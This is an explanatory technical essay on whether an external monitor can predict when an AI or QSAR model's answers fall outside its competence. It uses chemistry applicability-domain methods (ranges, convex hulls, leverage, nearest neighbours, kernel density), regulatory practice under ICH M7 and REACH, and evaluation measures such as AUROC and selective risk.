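# Can an external monitor tell when a model is outside its competence?

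## What the monitor sees and what it has to predict

An external monitor reads the inputs to an AI model and flags those on which the model is likely to be wrong. It has no access to the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), its activations (the numbers computed while producing an answer) or any score the model attaches to its output. Many people who depend on AI systems have no more access than this, because the company that built the model keeps its workings private. Whether such a monitor can work depends on what "likely to be wrong" means and what information the monitor has besides the input.

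Drug manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in the product, and an international guideline, ICH M7, covers how to assess whether each of these impurities could damage DNA. Where there is no laboratory result, the company may run two QSAR models (quantitative structure-activity relationship models, which predict a molecule's properties from its structure), one built on expert rules and one on statistics from past experiments. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes two such impurities, cyclohexyldiphenylphosphine and its oxide. The rule-based model flagged neither as a concern. The statistical model also predicted "negative", meaning harmless, but marked both molecules as outside its applicability domain, the region of chemistry where its predictions have a given reliability. The phosphine group,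 a part of the molecule built around phosphorus, had triggered the warning. Reviewers then looked up two close relatives, triphenylphosphine and its oxide. Both had tested negative in the Ames test, a standard test for mutations in bacteria, so the reviewers concluded that the impurities were harmless too. The analogy suggests that the statistical model's predictions were correct even though both molecules were outside its domain.

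### Competence

The target model is the AI system whose reliability is in question, here the statistical QSAR model. Both it and a monitor work on a representation, a list of numbers that describes the input. For a molecule, the list may be ones and zeros that mark which fragments are present. For a sentence, it is usually an embedding, which a trained neural network computes. The monitor's representation may not resemble the target model's, and an outsider usually cannot tell how closely the two agree.

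A model's competence is the set of inputs on which its expected error is below a stated limit. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, give a version for one input at a time. Write f(x) for the true answer on input x, f̂(x) for the model's answer, and E for an error function, which may simply count right and wrong or may measure the size of a miss. The user picks a tolerance δ and a probability ε. The model is δ-ε competent at x if

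p( E(f(x), f̂(x)) < δ | x, f̂ ) > ε

or in words, if its answer is close enough with high enough probability. Despite what the letter suggests, a larger ε is the stricter demand.

When an answer can only be right or wrong, the two definitions are equivalent, since an expected error below 5% is the same as a probability above 95% of being right. They can give different verdicts when errors vary in size. Suppose a model misses by 0.1 units in 99 cases out of 100 and by 50 units in the remaining one. Its average error is about 0.6, so it fails a limit of 0.5 on expected error. But it passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and ε at 0.95, because 99% of its errors are within the tolerance. Which verdict is better depends on how much harm a single large error would do.

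When the model is fixed and the true answer is known, the model's answer on x is either within tolerance or not, so no probability is involved. Rajendran and LeVine need probability because nobody knows the true answer when the model gives its own. Language models add another source of chance because they can answer the same question differently on different tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, asking each question six times. About half of what the models lost on the strictest consistency score came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes.

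An external monitor is also limited by its own representation of x. At best, it can estimate the model's average error over all inputs that look the same in that representation. If the model gets half of those inputs right and half wrong, no monitor using that representation can tell them apart. Rajendran and LeVine get around this by computing their score from the target network's internal layers, so their method is not an external monitor. They also assume, out of caution, that the model is never competent on out-of-distribution inputs, which are drawn from a different source than the training data. The phosphines show the downside this assumption can have.

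### Unusual, hard and wrong

An input is unusual if it is unlike most of a body of data, usually the training set. It is hard if most of a group of solvers, either people or models, fail on it. Whether the target model gets it wrong depends on that input and that one model. These three properties often occur together, which is why a monitor has a chance of predicting the model's errors, but each also occurs without the others.

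Protein degraders are unusual drug molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. The larger kind, called heterobifunctionals, all break the customary limits on a drug's size and make-up. *Application of machine learning models for property prediction to targeted protein degraders* (Peteani, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the drug company Novartis's measurements up to the end of 2021 and tested them on later ones. Degraders made up less than 6% of the data. In predicting how fast rat liver enzymes clear a molecule, the models had an average error of 0.28 logarithmic units on heterobifunctionals and 0.29 on all molecules together. They were less accurate on heterobifunctionals when predicting permeability, with an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.25 on all molecules. Even so, the rate of misclassification into high and low risk never exceeded 14.5%.

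Current models correctly answer some questions that people find hard. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, found 18 that all eleven strong models answered correctly but at most half of the human participants did. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, so that number will not carry over to ordinary use, but it is a reason not to use human difficulty as a proxy for a model's errors.

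In the same benchmark, models get some inputs wrong that are neither unusual nor hard, such as a picture of coffee mugs with a question asking how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together had 11. Within a single model, too, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. These results count against any monitor that works by resemblance, but the benchmark exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that at least one model had failed. This removed the plainly easy questions, which a monitor could have correctly marked as safe.

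Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much the difference between unusual inputs and wrong outputs matters for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They call the set of inputs that a given model gets right its model scope, and point out that this set is likely to change if another network replaces the model, even if the task and training data stay the same. They then simulated a perfect detector of unusual images, which was possible because they knew which images they had added. In the most favourable setting, the added images showed objects outside the classifier's categories, so it was bound to get every one wrong. The perfect detector still caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because the classifier also misread some ordinary images. Novel images supplied most of the errors in this setting, so the detector would catch a smaller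 share if there were fewer of them.

The detector also rejects correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs by a factor of two, accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so a detector that flagged every brightened photograph would have rejected a correct answer four times out of five. One of their networks also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, and checking whether those images came from the same source as the training data could not have revealed the errors.

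### Grades of access

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they guard against: operating conditions that the designers never intended, inputs unlike the training data, and misbehaviour of the model itself. In their scheme, monitors for misbehaviour use the model's internal states or its outputs. An external monitor also tries to detect misbehaviour, but it has no access to the internal states. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA similarly distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal picture of the situation. External monitors can't see that internal picture, but they differ a good deal in what other information they have.

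| The monitor has | What it can compute | Can its score differ between two target models with the same training data? |
|---|---|---|
| The input alone | How rare, garbled or difficult the input looks by general standards | No |
| The input and the training data | How far the input lies from the training examples | No |
| The input and a record of past mistakes | How often this model failed on similar inputs | Yes |
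| The input and the model's answer | Whether the answer looks right for that input | Yes |

Some chemistry tools already include monitors that use the training data. *Structure-Based Prediction and Ranking of PFAS Groundwater Mobility* presents a tool for PFAS, a family of long-lived fluorinated pollutants, that issues a warning and withholds its prediction when a compound is too far from the training compounds. Such checks can greatly restrict a model's use. In *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction*, Zhu and Liu (2026) compared 20,793 untested PFAS with the 209 used to train a model. Only 26% were close enough, by their criterion, to use the model without caveat.

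The last column of the table shows the limit on what a monitor can learn from the input and the training data. On the questions of Kelly and colleagues, single-try accuracy ranged from 68.7% for the weakest model to 97.8% for the strongest, yet a score computed from the question alone would rank the questions identically for both. A record of past mistakes lets an outsider learn about a particular model, but someone has to have marked the answers, and the record applies only to the model that produced them. Between the writing of those questions and the final test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models used to calibrate them, and routed its traffic to a successor. A monitor fitted to the old model's mistakes would have kept flagging questions that the old model was likely to get wrong, even though the successor was now answering them.

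A monitor that can read the model's answer can check it instead of predicting whether it will be correct. Whether a monitor can judge before there is an answer is a harder and less settled question, and monitors that see the answer serve as a comparison.

### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, independently of any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input the model got wrong has a higher score than a randomly chosen input it got right, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect monitor reaches 1.

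An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which two groups it compares. Research on out-of-distribution detection usually compares unusual inputs with ordinary ones, which can make a detector look more or less useful than it is. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, found detectors that were on average near chance at spotting unusual inputs. Yet in the median case, withholding predictions where those detectors scored highest lowered the error more than withholding at random. In toxicology, the AUROC often measures how well the target model itself ranks toxic molecules above harmless ones. By that measure, the models in *ToxLens* (2026) averaged 0.77 on the quarter of test molecules least like the training set and 0.86 on the quarter most like it, though several of the individual toxicity tests did not follow this trend.

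Two other numbers describe what a user gets at a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and accepted error is the error rate among them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) calls accepted error "selective risk" and defines it as the average error over all inputs, with rejected inputs counted as zero, divided by the coverage. A stricter threshold generally lowers both coverage and accepted error.

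Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and a monitor catches 70% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct answers. It flags 35 errors and 190 correct answers, so 16% of the flagged answers are wrong, and a reviewer will find about five correct answers for every mistake. The other 775 answers are accepted, for a coverage of 77.5%. They include the 15 errors the monitor missed, so the error rate among accepted answers is 1.9%, down from 5% without the monitor. If the monitor outputs only flag or no flag, its AUROC is 0.75. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm an error does, which AUROC doesn't measure.

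Nor does it reflect how often the model fails to begin with. The same monitor, with the same 70% and 20%, gives very different results on a better or a worse model:

| Errors per 1,000 inputs | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 205 | 3% | 79.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 225 | 16% | 77.5% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 300 | 47% | 70.0% | 8.6% |

A low error rate on accepted cases may therefore reflect the quality of the model more than that of the monitor. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) makes the same point about curves that plot error against coverage. A group of networks voting together can have the better curve merely because it makes fewer mistakes. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a summary measure based on the risk of undetected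 failures, a risk that is 15 in 1,000 in the worked example. Switching to this measure substantially changed the rankings of methods on five of six data sets, so the choice of measure can determine which method looks best.

The toxicology case allows the same calculation with real molecules. Amberg and colleagues pooled Ames results from drug companies' private collections. For 7,978 molecules, both models were in domain and predicted "harmless", but 8.1% of these molecules were mutagens. For another 2,027, the rule-based model predicted "harmless" while the statistical model was out of domain, and 11.8% were mutagens. Suppose a company treated all 10,005 as harmless and used the statistical model's out-of-domain result as its monitor. This monitor would wrongly flag about 20% of the correct verdicts, the same as the invented monitor, but it would catch only 27% of the errors, for an AUROC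 of 0.54. The error rate among accepted verdicts would fall from 8.8% to 8.1%. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible for any monitor to catch, because the Ames test does not always give the same result twice. Amberg and colleagues put the 8.1% in the same range as the test's own reproducibility.

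## Applicability domains in chemistry

QSAR models predict a molecule's properties from descriptors, which are numbers that describe its structure. To build the simplest kind, a chemist computes a few descriptors, such as size or tendency to dissolve in fat, for molecules of known toxicity, then fits an equation that gives each descriptor a weight. The chemist can then predict a new molecule's toxicity without an experiment by putting its descriptors into the equation. Other QSAR models are neural networks or lists of expert rules about dangerous molecular fragments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, coordinates rules on chemical safety. According to its *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007), all QSAR models rest on the premise that molecules with similar structures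 behave similarly.

Regulators turned to these models because laboratories could not test chemicals fast enough. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency listed about 70,000 industrial chemicals, with about 1,000 more added each year, according to Tetko, Sushko and colleagues (2008) in *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis*. Laboratories had measured even simple properties for only a small fraction of these chemicals. The European Union's REACH law was then about to require registration of more than 30,000 substances, at an estimated testing cost of €5 billion over 11 years. Tetko and colleagues trained their models on 644 molecules of known toxicity to a single-celled organism and used them to predict the toxicity of 48,774 substances from a European inventory. With about 76 predictions for every training molecule, some of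 the substances were bound to have structures that the training data did not cover.

A QSAR equation returns a number even for structures outside its applicability domain. Sushko (2012), in *Applicability domain of QSAR models*, compares this to the approximation sin x ≈ x, which holds only when x is small, though nothing in the formula shows where it stops working. At x = 0.1 the error is below 0.2%, but at x = 3 the approximation gives 3 when the true value is 0.14.

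The OECD's member countries responded with the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), which says that a model for regulatory use should come with a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability", suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The 2007 guidance defines the domain as the "response and chemical structure space" in which the model predicts with a given reliability. "Response" refers to the predicted property, so the domain of a model trained only on weakly toxic substances excludes strongly toxic ones, even if their structures resemble those it was trained on.

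This definition is close to one of competence because it depends on how reliable the predictions are. But nobody can observe how reliable a prediction is for an untested molecule, so most methods for drawing the boundary measure the molecule's distance from the training set. They detect unusual molecules, and the user has to assume that those are the ones the model gets wrong. The OECD warns that predictions inside the domain can still be unreliable. It also describes a trade-off in which a narrower domain gives better predictions for fewer chemicals. It asks developers to draw a separate domain for each model, based on the model's descriptors and statistical method as well as its training set, which an outsider who has only the training set cannot fully do.

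### What regulators do with the boundary

*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, lets a company submit a QSAR result in place of a test if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain. The law also requires a scientifically valid model, a result adequate for the decision, and proper documentation.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) gives officials a checklist for judging such submissions. The second edition (2024) adds a form for results that combine several predictions. In the 2023 version, an official checks whether the input is correct, the substance is in the domain, the prediction is reliable and the prediction fits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the prediction "should not be considered further" without a valid justification, such as that the test is technically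 impossible but the assessment still needs a number. For substances near the boundary, whether the prediction is considered further depends on the reliability check.

The reliability check draws on more than the domain does. It includes the model's record on similar substances with known test results, preferably ones outside the training set. A good record can count in favour of a prediction even when the substance is formally outside the domain, because developers may have drawn the boundary before anyone had tested molecules of that kind. The check also covers a failure specific to models built on fragments, which may predict no toxic effect because they never learned about a fragment in the substance. A user can easily mistake this prediction for evidence of safety. According to the OECD, a thorough reliability check may offer more insight than the domain.

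The European Chemicals Agency, which evaluates REACH submissions, is similarly flexible. In its *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation* (2024), a set of answers to companies' questions, the agency says it will not reject a prediction just because one descriptor is slightly out of range, if the model predicts closely related substances well. It accepts whatever definition of the domain the developer supplies, because experts have long disagreed about which is best. But it usually rejects predictions from the Danish QSAR Database, which marks each prediction as in or out of domain without explaining why.

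Drug regulators do not accept an out-of-domain result as evidence of safety. Under ICH M7, two negative QSAR predictions can put an impurity in Class 5, which is for impurities that raise no concern about mutations. One negative prediction and one out-of-domain result are not enough, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023). The company has to add evidence, such as test results on closely related compounds (the evidence that cleared the phosphines), expert judgement on whether the structure can react with DNA, or an in-domain prediction from another model of the same type.

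The agency nevertheless considers it unlikely that a mutagen would be out of domain, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. The data pooled by Amberg and colleagues support this only in part. Of the 1,558 molecules that were out of domain for both models, 11.8% were mutagens, compared with 17% of the whole collection and 8.1% of the molecules that both models predicted to be non-mutagenic.

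The extra review can also go against the company. Amberg and colleagues describe an impurity that raised no alert in the rule-based model, although the model's output included a feature shared with a known mutagen. The impurity was outside the statistical model's domain. A second statistical model highlighted the molecule's oxime group, a unit of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and the closest tested relatives with that group were mutagens. The reviewers therefore put the impurity in Class 3, which means it needs a test or a strict limit. Reviews like this are regularly needed when a domain is used. Among drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% of the impurities had an out-of-domain result.

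### Descriptor ranges and convex hulls

The methods below need only the training molecules and a representation, so an external monitor could run them. This section compares them on a toy training set of five molecules with one descriptor, whose values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training set and rejects any molecule that falls outside a range. One group in the study by Tetko and colleagues applied this rule to fragment counts, treating a new molecule as infinitely far from the training set if any of its counts was outside the range. The rule is not based on a fragment's chemical effect. For example, chemists sometimes attach a protecting group called BOC to a molecule to stop part of it from reacting. Amberg and colleagues point out that this group can turn a negative prediction into an out-of-domain result, even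 though it blocks reactions. Reviewers can instead run the model on the molecule without the group.

With several descriptors, the ranges form a box, and much of the box may be empty. Suppose the large training molecules all dissolve in fat and the small ones all dissolve in water. A large, water-soluble molecule would then fall within both ranges but be unlike anything in the training set. More descriptors leave more of the box empty. If the training data fill a ball that just touches the sides of the box, the ball takes up 79% of the box with two descriptors and only 0.25% with ten. Rotating the box to line up with the main directions of the data removes some empty corners but leaves the gaps between separate clusters.

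The box can also be too strict. A new molecule from the same source as 644 training molecules has a 2 in 645 chance of falling outside the range of a given descriptor, because each of the 645 molecules is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value. With 100 unrelated descriptors, its chance of falling outside at least one range is 27%.

A convex hull fits the data more tightly. It is the smallest shape without dents that contains every training molecule, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new molecule is inside if its descriptors exactly match some weighted average of the training molecules' descriptors, with no negative weights. The large, water-soluble molecule would probably be outside the hull.

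A convex hull includes any empty regions between the training points. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of points arranged in a circle, where the hull includes the empty middle. A single odd training molecule also stretches the hull, so everything between it and the rest counts as inside. But if the descriptors outnumber the training molecules, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and almost every new molecule falls outside it. QSAR models can have hundreds or thousands of descriptors, so a monitor may have to compress them to a few before it can use a hull.

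### Leverage

Leverage comes from the statistics of fitting straight lines. Noise in the training data makes a fitted line uncertain in its height and in its slope. An error in the slope does no harm at the centre of the data, and does more harm the further out the line goes. Leverage, written h, combines the two uncertainties. For any number of descriptors the formula is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where x is the list of the new molecule's descriptors, with a 1 added for the equation's constant term, and X is the table of such lists for the training molecules. With a single descriptor this becomes

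h = 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where N is the number of training molecules and x̄ is their average. The first term comes from the height of the line and the second from its slope. The toy set has five molecules with an average of 3, and their squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. So h = 0.2 + (x − 3)²/10.

If each measurement has noise with variance σ², the error in predicting a new measurement has variance σ²(1 + h), where h is the leverage. The 1 accounts for the noise in the new measurement, and h for the uncertainty in the fitted line. At the centre, where x = 3, the leverage is 0.2 and the variance is 1.2σ². At x = 8, the leverage is 0.2 + 25/10 = 2.7 and the variance is 3.7σ², so the typical error is about 1.8 times as large as at the centre.

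The average leverage over the training set is always (K + 1)/N, where K is the number of descriptors and N is the number of training molecules. An Italian group in the study by Tetko and colleagues rejected molecules with more than three times this average. In the toy set the cut-off is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, so the molecule at 8 is far outside. The molecule at 6 has a leverage of 1.1 and passes, although it is beyond every training molecule, so the rule allows a little extrapolation, which a linear model can tolerate.

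The formula gives the exact variance of the error, which no other method here can do. This works only because the monitor and the model share one representation and the property is a linear function of it, with independent noise of constant size. Suppose instead that the property is the square of the descriptor, with no noise. The training values are then 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and the best-fitting line is 6x − 7. A chemist would estimate σ at about 2.2 from how far the line misses the training values, and the leverage formula would then put the typical error at x = 8 at about 4.2. The line predicts 41 there, but the true value is 64, so the actual error is 23.

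Using the same representation as the model matters just as much. If the model also used a second descriptor that the monitor lacked, a molecule could have the average value of 3 on the first descriptor and an extreme value on the second, and the monitor would still give it the lowest possible leverage. Two of the groups in the study by Tetko and colleagues used leverage with linear models whose descriptors differed, so their leverage values for the same molecule were not comparable.

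Leverage also ignores gaps in the training data. If the training set had molecules only at 1 and 5, a new molecule at 3 would still have the lowest leverage. This is right if the true relationship is a straight line, because measurements at both ends determine the middle, but they don't determine the middle of a curve.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A more local method takes the average distance from a new molecule to its k nearest training molecules. Tetko and colleagues describe a version, from a group at the University of North Carolina, with the cut-off

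ȳ + Zσ

where ȳ is the average distance from the training molecules to their own k nearest neighbours, σ is now the standard deviation of those distances, and Z is a number that the user picks, typically 0.5. With k = 2, the five toy molecules give ten distances, eight of them 1 and two of them 2. Their average is 1.2 and their standard deviation 0.4, so the cut-off is 1.4. A new molecule at 5.5 lies 0.5 and 1.5 from its two nearest neighbours, for an average of 1.0, and the monitor accepts it. A molecule at 6 averages 1.5 and fails, although it passed on leverage. The cut-off is strict enough that the training molecules at 1 and 5 would fail too if the monitor compared them with the other four.

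The North Carolina group measured these distances using only the descriptors that its modelling procedure had selected, and averaged the results over hundreds of models. The distance therefore depends closely on the target model. An outsider who does not know which descriptors the model uses has to include all of them or guess which ones to include.

Schultz and colleagues object that there is no single right way to measure distance. A user can choose among formulas for the distance between two points and among ways of combining many distances into one. Units also matter, since a descriptor that runs into the hundreds will dominate one that runs from 0 to 5 unless the user rescales them. And if only the nearest neighbor counts (k = 1), a molecule beside a lone outlier in the training set scores as well as one in a dense region.

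A common way to compare molecules is by their fingerprints, which are lists that record the fragments each molecule contains. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a software library with more than 30 kinds. Some record which fragments from a fixed set are present. Others use a formula to assign each small neighbourhood of atoms in the molecule to a position in the list.

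Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments that two molecules share, divided by the number of different fragments they have between them:

T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of fragments in each molecule, and c is the number they share. The formula subtracts c so that shared fragments are not counted twice. If one molecule has 8 fragments, another has 10 and they share 6, the similarity is 6/(8 + 10 − 6) = 6/12 = 0.5. The Tanimoto distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it is also 0.5. A monitor can compute the distance from a new molecule to every training molecule and reject the new molecule if the distance to its nearest neighbour, or the average distance to its nearest few, is too large.

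Tanimoto similarity gives every fragment equal weight, while a toxic effect may depend on just one. Suppose a new molecule has all ten fragments of a harmless training molecule plus one more, which reacts with DNA. The similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, and the monitor accepts the molecule. Chemists call a pair like this, in which a small change in structure causes a large change in effect, an activity cliff. The measure can also be too strict with small molecules. A molecule whose 5 fragments all appear in a training molecule with 20 has a similarity of only 0.25 to it. When ECHA judges whether a company has chosen suitable relatives, its experts consider whether the comparison makes sense for the property in question, and they do not use the Tanimoto number.

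### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation places a small bump over each training example and adds up the bumps. The sum is high where examples crowd together and low in gaps and hollows, so the domain can consist of several separate regions of any shape. Schultz and colleagues, who work on the properties of materials, first rescale every descriptor to the same spread, because they use a single width, the bandwidth, for the bumps in all directions. Their bump is a rounded cap called the Epanechnikov kernel, which falls to zero at a distance of one bandwidth. With one descriptor and bandwidth b, the density at x is

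f(x) = (1/Nb) Σ ¾(1 − uᵢ²), with uᵢ = (x − xᵢ)/b

and the sum includes only the training examples less than one bandwidth away. The table applies this to the toy set, with a bandwidth of 1.5 and no rescaling, alongside the other measures.

| New molecule at | Range (1 to 5) | Leverage (cut-off 1.2) | Mean distance to two neighbours (cut-off 1.4) | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Inside | 0.2, inside | 0.5, inside | 0.21 |
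| 5 | Inside | 0.6, inside | 0.5, inside | 0.16 |
| 6 | Outside | 1.1, inside | 1.5, outside | 0.06 |
| 8 | Outside | 2.7, outside | 3.5, outside | 0 |

The molecule at 6 has about a quarter of the density at the centre, and the user's cut-off determines whether it is in the domain. The bandwidth also affects the result, since a bandwidth below 1 would give this molecule a density of zero and a very large one would smooth over the gaps that the method is supposed to find. This kernel cannot rank distant molecules, because those at 8 and at 80 both have a density of zero.

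Schultz and colleagues compute the density from the training examples' descriptors alone and use the target model only to set the cut-off. In one version, they label held-out materials as inside or outside the domain by the size of the model's error, then look for the density that best separates the two groups. A monitor without access to such errors must use a conventional cut-off, such as three times the average leverage or a Z of 0.5, which Tetko and colleagues call arbitrary.

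Chemists also use distances that no external monitor can compute, because they require the models' own predictions. A German group in the same study trained 100 neural networks and described each molecule by the 100 predictions they made for it. The group counted two molecules as close if their predictions were correlated across the networks, regardless of their structures. Tetko and colleagues got their best results from another measure of this kind, how much the predictions of several models disagreed. The designers of an external monitor have to choose a representation that doesn't depend on these predictions.

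## How the choice of representation decides what counts as far

An external monitor cannot measure how far an input lies from the training data until its designer has chosen a representation and a metric, which is a rule for turning two lists of numbers into one distance. Different choices can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a training molecule weighs 300 daltons, the usual unit of molecular mass, and has a value of 2 on a base-ten logarithmic scale of how much more soluble it is in fat than in water. New molecule A weighs 310 daltons and also has a value of 2. New molecule B weighs 300 daltons and has a value of 6. The straight-line distance from the training molecule is 10 for A and 4 for B. If the designer records weight in kilodaltons instead, A's distance shrinks to 0.01 while B's stays at 4, so B is now farther. If the designer drops the solubility scale, B's distance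 becomes zero, even though its ratio of fat solubility to water solubility is 10,000 times that of the training molecule.

Rescaling the descriptors to the same spread, as Schultz and colleagues do, removes the effect of units, but every descriptor then counts equally whether or not it affects the property, like the fragments in Tanimoto distance. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for correlations between descriptors:

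d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training examples and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. A step counts for less in directions where the training examples vary a lot. Leverage is the same quantity in another form, h = 1/N + d²/(N − 1). For the toy molecule at 8, d² is 25/2.5 = 10, which gives the leverage of 2.7 found earlier.

In theory, changing units does not alter the Mahalanobis distance. But while the distance worked well on small image collections, it was unstable on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that normalising the features solved much of the problem.

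### Density changes with the description

Estimating density instead of distance does not avoid the choice. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and every length x is equally likely. The density is 1 everywhere, so no tile is more unusual than another. Now suppose the monitor records each tile's area, u = x². Tiles with sides between 0.10 and 0.11 metres make up 1% of the output, and their areas span 0.0021 square metres. Tiles with sides between 0.90 and 0.91 metres also make up 1%, but their areas span 0.0181. The same number of tiles is spread over almost nine times the range. The exact rule is

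density of u = density of x / |du/dx| = 1/(2x)

which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9, a ninefold difference. A monitor that used areas would treat the large tile as the more unusual one. A monitor that used √x would do the opposite, because the large tile would then have three times the density of the small one. All three descriptions contain exactly the same information.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this rule to prove a much more general result. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, they construct a reversible change of representation that makes the density at every input equal its score. The change only stretches and squeezes a single coordinate. Because the score can be chosen freely, the new densities can reverse the original ranking of the inputs.

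Requiring the new representation to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, does not help. With two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of any two inputs without changing the overall distribution. They reshape a small region so that the data fill it evenly, rotate its central part by half a turn, with the rotation fading to zero at the edge, and then undo the reshaping.

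The proofs assume that the monitor has the true density, so more data or a better density model would not help. They do not show that density fails with every representation in use, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design input features to mislead a monitor. But engineers choose cameras and file formats for reasons unrelated to spotting anomalies, and even ordinary pixel values can mislead a monitor. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black and about one in 1,000 is white. The shades of black take up 1,000 times as much of the colour space as white does, so black and white pixels have the same density. A density monitor would accept the white pixels and flag only a rare dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

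Text cannot be stretched in this way, but it involves similar choices, such as how to cut a sentence into pieces before assigning probabilities. The choice of categories matters too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breed frequencies gives a typical dog's breed a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

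A ratio of two densities does survive any reversible change of description, because both densities change by the same factor. Li and colleagues argue that a detector of out-of-distribution inputs needs such a ratio, namely the density of inputs from elsewhere divided by the density of familiar ones. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the others a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging inputs where the familiar density is lowest gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it also flags familiar inputs far below 0. Flagging the highest values, as the ratio would, gives 0.92. (The AUROCs in this section compare out-of-distribution inputs with familiar ones, not errors with correct answers.)

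To use the ratio, the designer has to specify what the other inputs look like. For a competence monitor, the corresponding ratio compares inputs the target model gets wrong with inputs it gets right. Estimating this ratio requires a record of the model's past mistakes.

### Why distances lose contrast

Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, where distances between random points vary little relative to their average. If the coordinates of two random points all follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each coordinate adds 2 on average to the squared distance between them, so with d coordinates the typical distance is about √(2d). The random variation partly cancels across coordinates, and the standard deviation of the distance stays near 1 however many there are. Distances are therefore about 2.4, give or take 1, with 3 coordinates, and about 24.5, give or take 1, with 300.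 *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions, none below 20.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, prove that if the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average as the number of dimensions grows, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. They found the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the theorem means only that the gap between nearest and farthest grows more slowly than the distances themselves, not that it disappears. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, where the nearest neighbour is typically 1.97 away and the average point 2.87.

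Whether extra features hurt or help a monitor that measures distance depends on how many of them reveal that an input is unusual. Suppose an input is shifted by five standard deviations on one feature and is ordinary on all the others. With 3 features, its typical distance from a training example rises from 2.4 to 5.6, which is easy to detect. With 300, it rises from 24.5 to 25.0, which is well within the normal variation. But if the input is shifted by half a standard deviation on every feature, the extra features help. The typical distance rises from 24.5 to 26.0 with 300 features, and only from 2.4 to 2.6 with 3.

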